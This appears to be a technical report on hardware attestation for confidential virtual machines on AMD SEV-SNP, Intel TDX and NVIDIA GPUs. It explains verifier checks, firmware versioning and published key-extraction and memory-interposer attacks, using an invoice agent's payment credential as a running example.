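The quoting enclave is the Intel program that signs a TDX guest's evidence. Intel publishes the source with instructions that fix the operating system, the compiler and the other tools. CENSUS rebuilt the enclave, and the rebuilt program had the same hash as the one Intel had signed.

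CENSUS could not do the same for the TDX module, which computes MRTD. In April 2025, Intel offered no tools or documentation for reproducing the module's hash, so customers had to rely on someone else to tell them which value was good. The field meant to identify the module's signer was also empty, which Intel described as normal when Intel is the signer.

A matching rebuild is good evidence that the original build machine added nothing to the published source. It would not expose a back door in the source itself, or a compromised compiler that both builders used, because that compiler would insert the same malicious code into both builds.

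### What a transparency log adds

A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but cannot remove them without being detected. The operator arranges the entries in a hash tree, much as dm-verity arranges disk blocks, and publishes the root. Anyone who has kept an earlier root can check that the current log still contains all the earlier entries. Sigstore's log, Rekor, records software signatures.

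A log is most useful against an attack on a single customer. Suppose a thief uses the developer's signing key to sign a special version of the invoice agent for one firm. Without a log, the developer might never learn that this version exists. If the verifier accepts only logged hashes, the thief has to publish the hash in the log, where the developer can notice a release it did not make. If builds are reproducible, outsiders can also rebuild each logged release from the published source and question any that does not match.

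However, a log only makes an attack visible, and only if someone monitors it. An attacker may have stolen the credential before anyone reads the entry. A log also doesn't prevent rollback, because the entry for version 6 stays in it after the developer has fixed the flaw. Spina and colleagues list a transparency log in their table of threats as a defence against false reports of attestation results, but they rely on signatures and IMA to defend against malicious code in the supply chain.

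### The identity block

The verifier can list exact digests, or it can accept any image from a named signer above a minimum version. SEV-SNP supports the signer policy through the identity block, a record of 96 bytes that the guest's owner signs before launch. AMD defines these fields:

| Field | Bytes | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Launch digest | 48 | The digest the owner expects |
| Family ID | 16 | A label of the owner's choice |
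| Image ID | 16 | Another label of the owner's choice |
| Format version | 4 | The version of the block's layout |
| Guest security version number | 4 | A number that the owner raises when an update fixes a security flaw |
| Policy | 8 | Restrictions on the guest, such as whether the host may debug it |

The owner signs the block with an "ID key". A second key, the "author key", can sign the ID key, so that the owner can replace the ID key without changing the identity that the verifier recognises. When the hypervisor issues the command that ends the launch, the secure processor checks the signatures and compares the digest and policy in the block with the guest's actual digest and policy. The guest runs only if every check passes, and its evidence then contains the labels, the security version number and the hashes of the keys.

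Asad and colleagues present the block as a way to stop a modified image before it runs, instead of detecting it afterwards. This works only if the hypervisor submits the owner's block. Under AMD's specification, the block is optional, and the hypervisor indicates whether there is one and supplies the public key with it. A dishonest administrator can therefore launch the edited invoice agent without a block, or with a block signed by a new key.

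A later check by the verifier protects the credential. Powell (2022) explains in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* that the guest's owner must check that the key hash in the evidence is the hash of the owner's own key. pkg.go.dev's *idkeydigest* (2025) documents verifier code with this check. At the "Equal" setting, the code returns an error if the reported hash is not on a list of accepted hashes.

It also matters who holds the signing key. According to Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration*, Azure's hypervisor gives each such virtual machine an identity block signed with Azure's private key. A verifier that relied on this key alone would accept any image Azure chose to sign, so it would not protect a firm that distrusts its cloud operator.

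The verifier must also enforce the minimum security version number, because AMD's launch checks do not. The host cannot relabel version 6 as version 7, because the owner's signature covers the number and the digest together.

### An urgent update under each policy

Suppose the PDF flaw becomes public while the firm is running version 6 of the invoice agent in the four configurations described above. The developer gives the fixed image security version number 7.

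| Step | List of exact digests | Named signer and minimum version |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare version 7 | Calculate four digests | Calculate four digests and sign four identity blocks |
| Let version 7 receive the credential | Add the four digests to the verifier's list | No change at the verifier |
| Stop version 6 from receiving it | Remove its four digests | Raise the minimum from 6 to 7 |
| If nobody takes the previous step | A host can still start version 6 and get the credential | The same |
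| If a thief can use the signing key | The thief's image is still not on the list | The thief's image gets the credential |

The signer policy is quicker in an emergency because new machines can get the credential as soon as they start. With exact digests, a machine that starts before somebody has updated the list doesn't get the credential, and payments to suppliers are delayed. Raising the minimum version also retires every older release at once, while a list of digests may still contain an old release that everyone has forgotten.

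Under either policy, the danger of rollback remains after the fix ships until somebody removes the old digests or raises the minimum. If the firm does this before the new machines are ready, any old machine that restarts will lose access. Machines already running version 6 keep their credential, so the firm must also shut them down, and replace the credential if an attacker may have taken it.

If the developer ships the fix with the version number still at 6, the verifier cannot use the number to tell the fixed image from the flawed one. ID keys also have no expiry date in AMD's format, so a verifier that checks only the author key will keep accepting a stolen ID key, even after it has been replaced, until someone blocks its hash.

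For the invoice agent, a list of exact digests seems the better choice. The firm has few images to track, and a few minutes' delay in paying suppliers does less harm than letting anyone with the signing key spend its money. A signer policy makes more sense for software that another company updates often and that runs in many configurations. The firm can also require both a signature and a listed digest, so that a mistaken entry in the list would not admit an unsigned image.

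### The insider who can deploy and approve

When a policy lists exact digests, whoever can edit the list decides which images get the credential. Suppose one employee can deploy images and register reference values. The employee changes the connector to the payment service so that it copies the credential to a private server, builds the image, calculates its digest and adds it to the list. The processor measures the image correctly, the verifier finds the digest on the list, and the key broker releases the credential. Under a signer policy, an employee who can use the signing key can do the same by signing the altered image.

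The usual remedy is to prevent the person who builds an image from approving it. The approver then needs an independent way to check the image's 96-character digest. If the build is reproducible, the approver can rebuild the image from reviewed source and compare the digests. Otherwise, the approver has to trust the digest a colleague supplied.

Spina and colleagues address this threat with what they call a composite baseline. They describe a "malicious tenant insider" as someone with valid deployment credentials who deploys compromised software, a tenant being a customer of the cloud. Their baseline divides the reference values into two parts:

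| Part | Who sets the values | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor baseline | Platform vendor | Kernel, operating system, monitoring programs |
| Tenant baseline | Operator of the application | Application containers |

The tenant cannot change or override the vendor's values. To enforce this, the verifier must be able to tell the two parts apart, for example because the vendor and the tenant each sign their own part with a different key. A mismatch with either part is a failure, and the machine loses access to its keys. Even a tenant's administrator therefore cannot approve a modified kernel or disable the monitoring by substituting another program.

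This does not stop the employee in the example, who has no need to touch the kernel. The payment connector belongs to the application, and the tenant sets the application's reference values. The vendor's monitoring programs might notice a connection to an unfamiliar server, but in this framework the application's operator also sets the list of permitted connections. In a passage on industrial systems, Spina and colleagues claim that the composite baseline keeps unauthorised code from running even if the attacker has valid credentials. That is true of the vendor's part, but it is true of the application only if those credentials do not let the attacker change the tenant baseline.

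The arrangement also makes tenants more dependent on the vendor. If a kernel flaw needs an urgent fix, the firm cannot approve a patched kernel until the vendor has published its measurement. If the vendor approves a bad kernel, that approval applies to every tenant. The verifier is another weak point, because it could issue false approvals if its settings were altered. Spina and colleagues recommend including a hash of those settings in the evidence so that someone else can check them.

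The framework does not list a compromised build system or a stolen signing key among the remaining risks, although its defence against malicious code in the supply chain depends on the build system and the key being secure. An intruder who controls the build system can add a back door before the image is signed, and the hardware security module will sign the result because the request comes from an authorised machine. The signature, the bill of materials and the digest will then all agree. An independent rebuild from reviewed source could reveal the change, but the framework does not require one as image evidence.

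## How hardware evidence is made and checked

The verifier has a list of approved digests, and the rented machine must prove that it started from an image whose digest is on the list. On SEV-SNP, the AMD Secure Processor writes the digest into an attestation report of about 1 kilobyte and signs the report.

The guest requests the attestation report and supplies 64 bytes that it chooses. It encrypts the request with a key that only it and the secure processor hold, so the hypervisor can block the request but cannot read or change it. The secure processor takes the digest and the platform's details from its own records, so a dishonest guest can put false data in the 64 bytes but cannot misstate its digest. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), the host can also request an attestation report about a guest, and the field for the guest's privilege level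 shows whether the guest or the host requested the report.

### The fields that matter for the credential

Asad and colleagues list the fields in version 5 of the format. These matter most for releasing the payment credential:

| Field | What it holds | Question for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The launch digest | Did the machine start from an approved image? |
| Guest policy | Rules fixed at launch, including whether the host may debug the guest | Can the host read the credential with a debugging command? |
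| Platform information | Which protections are on, and whether the firmware completed a memory check at start-up | Is the machine configured as the firm requires? |
| Firmware versions | Version numbers of the secure processor's firmware and the main processor's microcode | Does the machine run firmware with known flaws? |
| Mitigation vectors | Which fixes were active at launch, and which are active now | Is a fix in force, or only installed? |
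| Chip ID | A value unique to the processor | Is this one of the machines the firm expects? |
| Report data | The guest's 64 bytes | Is the evidence new, and which public key belongs to the guest? |

A guest with an approved digest can still allow debugging. For development, SEV-SNP has a command that decrypts a guest's memory for the host. The policy that permits this command is not part of the digest, so a host administrator could start the approved invoice agent with debugging allowed and the digest would still match. The administrator could then read the credential from memory. The verifier prevents this by rejecting any attestation report whose policy allows debugging.

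The policy can also require ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the guest's memory even in encrypted form. Without it, a hypervisor can sometimes infer data from patterns in the encrypted bytes. Another setting disables the hypervisor's commands for moving memory pages, which attackers have also used to infer data.

The attestation report contains four firmware values. The "current" value describes what is running now, the "reported" value determines the signing key, the "committed" value sets the lowest version allowed in a downgrade, and the "launch" value describes what was running when the guest started. Each value packs the version numbers of several components into 64 bits, in a layout that depends on the processor. On AMD's Milan and Genoa processors, the lowest byte is the bootloader's version. On the later Turin processors, the lowest byte belongs to another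 component and the bootloader's version is in the next byte, so a verifier that used the older layout would compare the wrong numbers.

The verifier must also compare each component separately. Microcode occupies the highest byte in both layouts, so if the verifier compared the 64-bit values as whole numbers, a value with newer microcode would pass even if the secure processor's firmware was too old.

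A recent version number shows that the firmware includes a fix, but the fix may not be active. The two mitigation vectors show which fixes were active at launch and which are active now. If the host turned on a fix after the invoice agent started, only the current vector includes it. The firm could then withhold the credential until the agent restarts with the fix in place.

The firm could keep a list of accepted chip IDs and release the credential only to machines that somebody has confirmed are in a guarded data centre. The agent then couldn't move to another machine until the firm had added that machine's chip ID to the list.

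### From AMD's root to the signing key

The verifier needs to know that the key that signed the attestation report belongs to an AMD chip, and AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines a chain of three keys for this purpose:

| Key | Type | What it signs | Life of its certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Root Key (ARK) | RSA, 4,096 bits | The certificate of the ASK | 25 years |
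| AMD SEV Key (ASK) | RSA, 4,096 bits | The certificates of VCEKs | 25 years |
| Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) | ECDSA, curve P-384 | Attestation reports | 7 years |

The root also signs its own certificate, but this doesn't prove that the certificate came from AMD, because anyone can create a self-signed certificate with AMD's name on it. Asad and colleagues therefore advise building a known copy of the root certificate into the verifier instead of downloading it for each check.

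Each VCEK is unique to one chip running one combination of firmware versions. AMD's Key Distribution Service creates the key's certificate on request, and the certificate contains the chip's identifier and those version numbers. The verifier therefore learns from AMD, rather than from the host, which firmware versions a signing key corresponds to.

AMD offers the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) for cloud providers that do not want customers to identify individual chips. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), the VLEK has its own intermediate key. AMD derives the VLEK from a secret that it keeps for each provider, and encrypts the key material for one chip before the provider loads it. Asad and colleagues consider its assurance equivalent to the VCEK's, except that the verifier cannot tell which chip signed. A firm that accepts only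 listed chips would therefore have to require the VCEK.

### Why old firmware cannot claim a new version

Before SEV-SNP, AMD's processors signed with one fixed key per chip, and the firmware version was only a field in the signed statement. An attacker could install old firmware, exploit a flaw in it to copy the key, and then sign statements claiming any version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how the VCEK is meant to prevent this.

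Each chip contains a secret root seed. Version numbers run from 0 to 255, and code that is fixed in the chip computes a seed for each version by repeated hashing:

seed 255 = root seed

seed (v − 1) = hash(seed v)

Seed 5 is therefore the root seed hashed 250 times, and seed 3 is the root seed hashed 252 times. Before the fixed code passes control to the updatable firmware, it locks the root seed and erases every seed above that firmware's version.

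Firmware version 5 can hash its seed twice to get version 3's seed. Firmware version 3 cannot compute version 5's seed, because it would have to reverse the hash twice, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it even once.

On Milan, the bootloader, the secure processor's SEV firmware and the microcode each have a version number and a chain of hashes. The result of one chain is the starting point for the next, so the signing key depends on all three versions.

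Asad and colleagues write that an attacker who has the key for one version cannot compute the key for any other. This may be true if the attacker has only the finished signing key, but not if the attacker controls firmware that holds a seed. AMD says that the key can be computed for any version up to the current one.

Suppose version 3 has a flaw that lets an attacker run code on the secure processor, and version 5 fixes it. The table shows what happens if the verifier's minimum is 3 or 5.

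| How the attestation report was signed | Minimum 3 | Minimum 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound version 5 firmware used key 5 | Accepted | Accepted |
| An attacker in version 3 firmware used key 3 and claimed version 3 | Forgery accepted | Rejected |
| The same attacker used key 3 and claimed version 5 | Rejected, because AMD's certificate for version 5 contains a different public key | Rejected for the same reason |
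| Sound version 5 firmware used key 3, on the host's instruction | Accepted | Sound machine rejected |

An attacker with key 3 can put any digest in the attestation report, including that of the approved invoice agent, so checking the digest more carefully would not help. The chain of hashes prevents the attacker from claiming a version later than 3, and the report is refused because version 3 is below the required minimum.

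The last row can occur in ordinary operation. After an update, a host may keep signing with the old key until its customers have fetched certificates for the new one, though AMD reduces the need for this by issuing certificates for versions it has not yet released. While the host still signs with the old key, the "current" field contains 5. That value does not justify accepting the machine, because an attacker with key 3 could also write 5 in that field. The minimum must apply to the reported version, because that version determines the key.

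A host can also install new firmware on trial and return to the previous version if something goes wrong. During the trial, the signing key's version never exceeds the committed version. The Linux kernel documentation describes a commit command that ends the trial and prevents the host from going back. Shen and Qin assume a stronger attacker, who can write old firmware directly to the motherboard's flash memory. The firm has to rely on the verifier's minimum against that attacker. Even that minimum fails if someone obtains the root seed, which Shen and Qin extracted from Milan chips.

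### The verifier's checks in order

Asad and colleagues describe six steps, from receiving the attestation report to checking its contents. The table lists each check separately, with a false claim that it would catch.

| Check | False claim it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the chip ID, processor family and reported version, and fetch the matching certificates and AMD's list of revoked ones | None yet, because these values are unverified and serve only to find the certificates |
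| 2. Compare the root with the stored copy, and check the signatures, dates and revocation status along the chain | An attacker's program made the signing key, but the attacker claims that it belongs to an AMD chip |
| 3. Compare the chip ID and versions in the certificate with those in the attestation report | The key belongs to version 3, but the attestation report gives version 5 |
| 4. Check the signature over the first 672 bytes of the attestation report | The host replaced the digest of an edited agent with an approved one |
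| 5. Compare the nonce with the one that the verifier issued | The host presents evidence from an earlier run as new |
| 6. Look up the digest in the list of reference values | The host presents an edited copy as the approved invoice agent |
| 7. Check the policy, platform information and mitigation vectors | The host claims that it cannot read the guest's memory, but debugging is allowed |
| 8. Compare each reported firmware version with its minimum | The host presents firmware with a known flaw as sound |
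| 9. Check the privilege level and the rest of the 64 bytes | Software at the wrong privilege level made the request, or someone substituted another public key for the guest's |

The verifier must do the first four checks before the others, because until it has verified the signature, it can't rule out that the host wrote any of the attestation report's contents. It can do the other checks in any order, since the report must pass all of them.

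A verifier that stopped after check 4 would accept the administrator's edited invoice agent because its attestation report is genuine. The host can also configure the firmware to leave attestation reports unsigned, with zeros in place of the signature. Check 4 must fail in that case, and the verifier's code should not skip it.

### How a nonce prevents replay

Suppose the approved invoice agent starts on Monday and the host keeps a copy of its attestation report. On Tuesday, the administrator starts the edited agent but sends the verifier Monday's report. The signature is valid and the digest is approved, because the report describes the agent that started on Monday.

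To prevent the host from reusing an old attestation report, the verifier issues a new nonce for each request, and the guest includes it in the 64 bytes it supplies for the report. A report made on Monday contains Monday's nonce, so the verifier rejects it on Tuesday. If the host replaces the nonce in the old report, the signature check fails. If the host requests a new report from the edited agent, the nonce is correct but the digest of the agent's image is wrong.

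The nonce must be hard to predict. If the verifier used a counter for its nonces, an attacker who briefly controlled an approved guest could collect attestation reports for future nonces and use them later. The verifier should also accept each nonce only once and only for a short time.

A nonce proves that the secure processor signed the attestation report after the verifier issued the number, but it does not make the measurement any newer. The host could also pass the nonce to an approved guest on another machine, so the 64-byte field usually includes a hash of the guest's public key too. A 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash fill the field exactly. To include more, the guest can hash a longer document and put that hash in the field.

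### What differs on Intel TDX

Intel's signed evidence, called a quote, is made in two steps. The TDX module first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. The quoting enclave, which runs outside the guest in its own small trusted execution environment, then turns the report into a quote that a remote verifier can check. The cloud provider deploys this enclave, so the verifier relies on the processor to protect the enclave from the provider's other software. On AMD, a separate processor does the signing.

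A quote also contains more measurements: MRTD, the four run-time registers, and a hash of the TDX module itself. The guest again supplies 64 bytes, which serve the same purposes as on AMD.

Intel's chain runs from its root through an intermediate authority to a Provisioning Certification Key for each processor, which certifies the key that signs the quote. CENSUS notes that Intel's certification service can derive the private half of the Provisioning Certification Key. Intel could therefore sign a false quote that passes every check on the chain, although CENSUS considers this unlikely. AMD is probably in a similar position, because it can issue certificates for versions that no chip has run yet and so must be able to compute the corresponding keys. Both designs therefore require the firm to trust the chip maker.

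### A second report for the graphics processor

If the invoice agent's language model runs on a rented graphics processor (GPU), the main processor's evidence does not show whether the GPU is genuine or has its memory protection on. The GPU must produce its own report, signed with a key from its manufacturer, and the verifier needs a second certificate chain or a second verification service to check it.

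Spina and colleagues give guidance on what such a check should include, but their framework does not require checks to follow it. The GPU's report should identify the model, its firmware and driver versions, and whether confidential-computing mode is on. Each GPU needs its own report, so a machine with eight NVIDIA H100s produces eight. If any one of them fails, the whole machine fails the check.

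The reports also have to belong together. Otherwise, the host could start the approved guest with a GPU whose memory protection is off, and answer the verifier with a report that a protected GPU made last week. Spina and colleagues therefore want the GPU's nonce to be a fixed function of the inputs to the main processor's nonce. One possible rule would be:

GPU nonce = hash("GPU" ‖ verifier's nonce ‖ hash of the guest's public key)

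The verifier knows all three inputs and can calculate the expected value itself. Last week's report contains a different value and fails.

However, a shared nonce doesn't prove that the GPU is attached to this guest. A malicious driver in the guest could send the nonce to a protected GPU in another machine and return that GPU's report. The firm can rule this out only if the guest's measurements identify the driver it runs, for example through a dm-verity root hash that covers the driver's disk.

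### The CENSUS test on Google Cloud

CENSUS tried to join the two kinds of evidence in practice. It used Google Cloud A3 machines with Intel Sapphire Rapids processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which it reached through a private preview programme, and published its results in April 2025. Intel offered a service for checking both devices together, but it did not work on Google Cloud at the time, so CENSUS built its own procedure:

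1. The client sends a nonce to the server in the confidential virtual machine.
2. The server creates a key pair and a certificate, and obtains a TDX quote that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks the quote's signature, measurements and nonce, and compares the hash with the certificate it received.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and checks that the server uses the same certificate.
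5. The server creates a second nonce, checks that the GPU's protection is on, and has the GPU attested.
6. The client checks the resulting token against NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service and a policy, and then uploads its workload.

CENSUS validated the TDX chain of keys and found no deviation from the expected design, and NVIDIA's service verified the GPU. The certificate connected the two results because the client received the GPU's token over a connection that ended in the guest it had just checked.

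This connection is weaker than the shared nonce that Spina and colleagues later proposed. The server chose the GPU's nonce, so the client could not tell from the nonce alone whether the GPU's report was new. It had to rely on the server's code to create a new nonce each time, and its only grounds for doing so were the measurements in the quote.

CENSUS also found several gaps:

- The GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver. A compromised driver could interfere with the set-up of the encrypted session between guest and GPU, so CENSUS recommends verifying the driver through the main processor's measurements.
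- After each restart, the guest had to put the GPU into a "ready" state before it could do any work, but this state did not appear in the attestation report.
- CENSUS could not divide the GPU among several tenants, and did not determine whether the cloud service, the hardware or the driver was the cause.
- Version 565 of NVIDIA's driver crashed the guest's kernel, while the deployment guide specified version 550.

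Later releases may have fixed the last two problems, which concern a preview service and particular software versions. The gap around the driver is more fundamental. A better GPU report could include a hash of the driver, but the GPU would have to get that hash from software on the main processor, so the firm with the invoice agent would still need evidence about that software.

### Whom the relying party trusts

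CENSUS checked its TDX quotes in two ways. In the first, the client fetched Intel's certificates and checked the quote itself. In the second, the client sent the quote to Intel Trust Authority, an online service that returned a signed token with the result. Both methods start from the same quote, but the second also relies on a service that could make a mistake.

Spina and colleagues call the basis for accepting evidence a trust anchor and distinguish three kinds:

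| Trust anchor | How the relying party learns the result | Whom it trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker's certificates alone | It checks the chain to AMD's or Intel's root, or has its own verifier do so | The chip maker, as manufacturer and issuer of certificates |
| Cloud provider's service | The provider does part of the checking and typically returns a signed token | The chip maker, and the provider to check and report honestly |
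| Hardware vendor's service | A service such as NVIDIA's returns a signed token | The vendor, both as manufacturer and as operator of the service |

They do not rank the three, because different customers can reasonably accept different ones. But they require each piece of evidence to come with a statement of its trust anchor, so the relying party can apply its own policy. One machine can combine several kinds, such as AMD's certificates for the main processor and NVIDIA's service for the GPU.

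For the invoice agent, the firm should check AMD's certificates with its own verifier before it releases the payment credential, because a cloud operator that ran the verification service could approve an agent it had edited.

If the firm uses a hardware vendor's service to verify evidence, it still has to check the signature on the token the service returns and compare the token's contents with the evidence it submitted. During its tests, CENSUS found a bug in Intel's service, which it attributes to error rather than malice. It warns that a client that skips the comparison trusts the service instead of the hardware. For the GPU, Spina and colleagues also allow verification against the vendor's certificate chain. Verification would then not depend on NVIDIA's service, so the agent could still get its credential when the service was down.

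## How evidence can be false

Every check on an attestation report assumes that only the processor can use its signing key. Releasing the payment credential afterwards also assumes that the guest's memory stays secret. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke both assumptions on server processors from AMD and Intel.

### A stolen key or an exposed memory

An attacker who has copied the signing key out of an AMD processor no longer needs a confidential virtual machine. A short program on a laptop can put the verifier's nonce, the approved invoice agent's digest and the attacker's public key into an attestation report and sign it with the copied key. The report passes every check, so the key broker encrypts the credential to the attacker's public key.

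Suppose the signing key is safe, but an attacker can read the guest's memory. The approved invoice agent starts, every field of its attestation report is true, and the key broker correctly releases the credential. The attacker then copies the credential from memory. An attacker who can also write to the memory could change the account number on an invoice that the agent has already checked.

| | Stolen signing key | Exposed memory |
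|---|---|---|
| Is the evidence true? | No | Yes |
| Does the key broker send the credential to the wrong party? | Yes | No |
| What can the attacker get? | Any secret that the broker would release to an approved image | The secrets in that guest's memory |
| Where does the attacker have to be? | Anywhere, after stealing the key | In control of the machine that runs the guest |

Releasing the credential is justified only if the evidence comes from genuine hardware. An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge that evidence, and the other checks cannot detect the forgery because the attacker writes every field they examine.

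If memory is exposed, the premise is still true, but the firm loses its credential, as it does with BadAML. The firm therefore has to assume that the processor is sound, because AMD's certificates show only that it is genuine.

### The root seed of the first SEV-SNP processors

A chip derives the signing keys for all its firmware versions from one root seed. Shen and Qin extracted this seed from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They tested EPYC 7413 chips on one model of server motherboard.

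Their attack needs no physical access. The attacker must fully control the host and be able to write to the flash memory that holds the motherboard's firmware, which is possible through a server's remote management controller. A dishonest administrator at the cloud operator could do both, and SEV-SNP is designed to protect against such an administrator. Shen and Qin recount that Buhren and colleagues had already extracted such seeds in 2021, but that attack typically required opening the server.

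An attacker who has the root seed can forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not released. The seed is part of the hardware, so a firmware update cannot replace it.

The attack has two parts. The first runs the attacker's code on the secure processor, using a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021, and the second extracts the seed. The two parts reached AMD separately:

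| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 January | Shen and Qin report the first part |
| 30 January | AMD asks them to keep it confidential until 12 May, instead of 24 February |
| 8 April | They report the second part |
| 29 April | AMD replies that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" |

AMD's reason was that the second part depends on the first, which exploits a flaw it had already disclosed. This is a weak reason. AMD's 2021 update did not remove the flaw, because the faulty code is permanently built into the chip and the host can always reinstall the old firmware. The update raised the firmware's version number so that an attacker running the old firmware could sign only with the old version's key, but extracting the root seed defeats that protection.

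AMD published a security brief about the first part. According to Shen and Qin, it recommends securing the flash memory, which an owner can do by reinstalling an official firmware image. That helps an owner who controls the server, but not a customer who distrusts the host, because the host would be the one reinstalling the firmware.

### Why a higher minimum version does not help

A minimum of version 5 was enough against an attacker who had only the key for version 3, but an attacker with the root seed can compute the version 5 key the same way the chip does. If the firm raises the minimum to 6, the attacker can compute that key too. AMD's service supplies a valid certificate each time, because the chip is real and AMD can't tell that somebody else also has the chip's seed. The mitigation vectors don't help either, since the attacker can claim that every fix is active.

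The verifier can instead refuse all Milan processors, but it needs a reliable way to recognise them. An attestation report states the processor's family and model, but a forger with a Milan seed could write a newer processor's values there. As Asad and colleagues explain, AMD signs the certificates of individual chips with a separate intermediate key for each processor family. The forger therefore cannot get a certificate for the Milan key under another family's intermediate key, so the verifier should reject certificates that chain through Milan's intermediate key.

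Requiring the VLEK, the signing key that AMD provides through cloud operators, would not make Milan safe. Shen and Qin point out that AMD relies on the chip's own VCEK to deliver the VLEK securely. The VLEK is therefore no more secure than the VCEK, and the ban has to cover both.

A ban also rejects every uncompromised Milan machine. If the firm needs Milan machines, it could list the chip IDs of those it knows and accept only those. An attacker who extracted a seed from a second-hand server would then fail, because AMD's certificate ties the key to that server's chip ID. But the administrator of a listed machine could extract its seed remotely and pass every check. Refusing the whole generation seems the better rule for a credential that can be used to spend the firm's money.

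Newer processors are better protected, though the evidence is limited. Shen and Qin found that AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs include a check that blocks the first part of the attack. They demonstrated the full extraction only on Milan. Most of their proposed remedies change the chip's fixed start-up code, its circuits or the way it derives keys, so they would mainly protect future processors.

### Two host attacks with updates

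Raising the minimum version helps when the attack doesn't reveal the root seed. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed that a host controlling the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware could read and write a SEV-SNP guest's memory and forge attestation reports, all without physical access. They reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025.

StackWarp, also from 2026, let an attacker corrupt data or divert the program's execution inside a guest. Shen and Qin write that AMD has released updates with higher version numbers for such flaws in its firmware and microcode, including those behind both attacks. The firm should set its minimum to the updated versions.

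### Two attacks through the memory modules

The Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks, both presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, require physical access to the server. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. Battering RAM works on DDR4 memory and TEE.fail on the newer DDR5.

Both affect SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment for single programs. They also matter for confidential virtual machines, because TDX's quoting enclave is an SGX program.

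| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with DDR5 |
| Cost of equipment | Under 50 euros | Under 1,000 dollars |
| Result on Intel | Reading and writing of protected memory, which can expose attestation keys | Attestation keys |
| Result on AMD | Possible loss of the guest's confidentiality and integrity | Signing keys from software inside a guest |
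| Fix for existing processors | None planned by AMD; partial protection on some newer Intel processors | None planned by AMD; none offered by Intel |

KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, states that the attack requires only limited access to a server's motherboard and leaves no trace. Battering RAM passes the start-up memory check that AMD added in response to BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same team. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers' explanation that the interposer turns malicious only later, "with just a flip of a switch". A verifier therefore cannot rule out Battering RAM because the memory check was completed.

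Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about 170,000 dollars. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs from second-hand parts for under 1,000 dollars. They also had to modify the host's operating system, which a hostile host operator can easily do.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", its best rating. With the stolen key, they could sign a false TDX quote on any computer. The machine had no missing updates, so requiring a newer minimum version would not have excluded it.

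On AMD, the researchers exposed memory and recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. They do not report extracting AMD's attestation key. One reason for the difference, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), is that Intel's attestation key is held in main memory, where the interposer can reach it.

Both results hold even when the guest is configured correctly. The AMD processor supported ciphertext hiding, but that restricts only the hypervisor, and an interposer reads the data on its way to the memory modules. If the invoice agent signed its payment orders with a private key, an attacker might recover that key in the same way.

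False evidence about the main processor also undermines the evidence about a graphics processor. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran a language model's user interface with no hardware protection. NVIDIA planned to rule this out by checking that the guest had started with an approved driver, but if the TDX quote is forged, the measurement of the driver is false too.

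### What the chip makers reply

AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (30 September 2025) acknowledges that Battering RAM could compromise a guest's confidentiality and integrity. It announces no fix, because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (28 October 2025) gives the same response to TEE.fail.

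Intel takes a similar position. Responding to Battering RAM and WireTap, an earlier DDR4 attack by the TEE.fail researchers, it writes that its memory encryption provides limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against tampering or replay. Intel had said this in 2021 and does not plan to register a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) adds Xeon 6 and the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable to the list of affected processors but does not change the position.

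Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have a mode that checks the integrity of memory. This mode gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. Intel does not claim that it stops TEE.fail, which only observes memory traffic.

A full repair needs new hardware. Both attacks work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. An older version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, but the server version dropped that design so that it could protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the encryption on current processors.

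Asad and colleagues defend the chip makers, arguing that these attacks confirm the decision to put physical attacks outside the threat model. This is a fair description of what the products can do. But Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the purpose of the technology as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. Customers who want that separation still have to trust whoever runs the chip not to open the case, and how much they give up depends on who runs it.

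### A large cloud, a small host and the attacker's own machine

For an invoice agent that really is running in a large cloud, the chip makers' reply is reasonable, since an administrator who works remotely may have no access to the server hall. *Proof of Cloud* also argues that a provider caught tampering with its own machines would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This argument is weaker for an employee than for the company. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to the motherboard.

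Trusting the cloud operator does not by itself protect against forged evidence. The same administrator could buy a server with an Intel processor, extract its attestation key at home and use the key to forge evidence for the verifier. The operator's physical security would not prevent this, because the attack does not involve the operator's machines. If the verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, it would accept the forgery and the administrator would get the credential. Trusting the operator therefore helps only if the verifier can tell that the evidence came from the operator's cloud.

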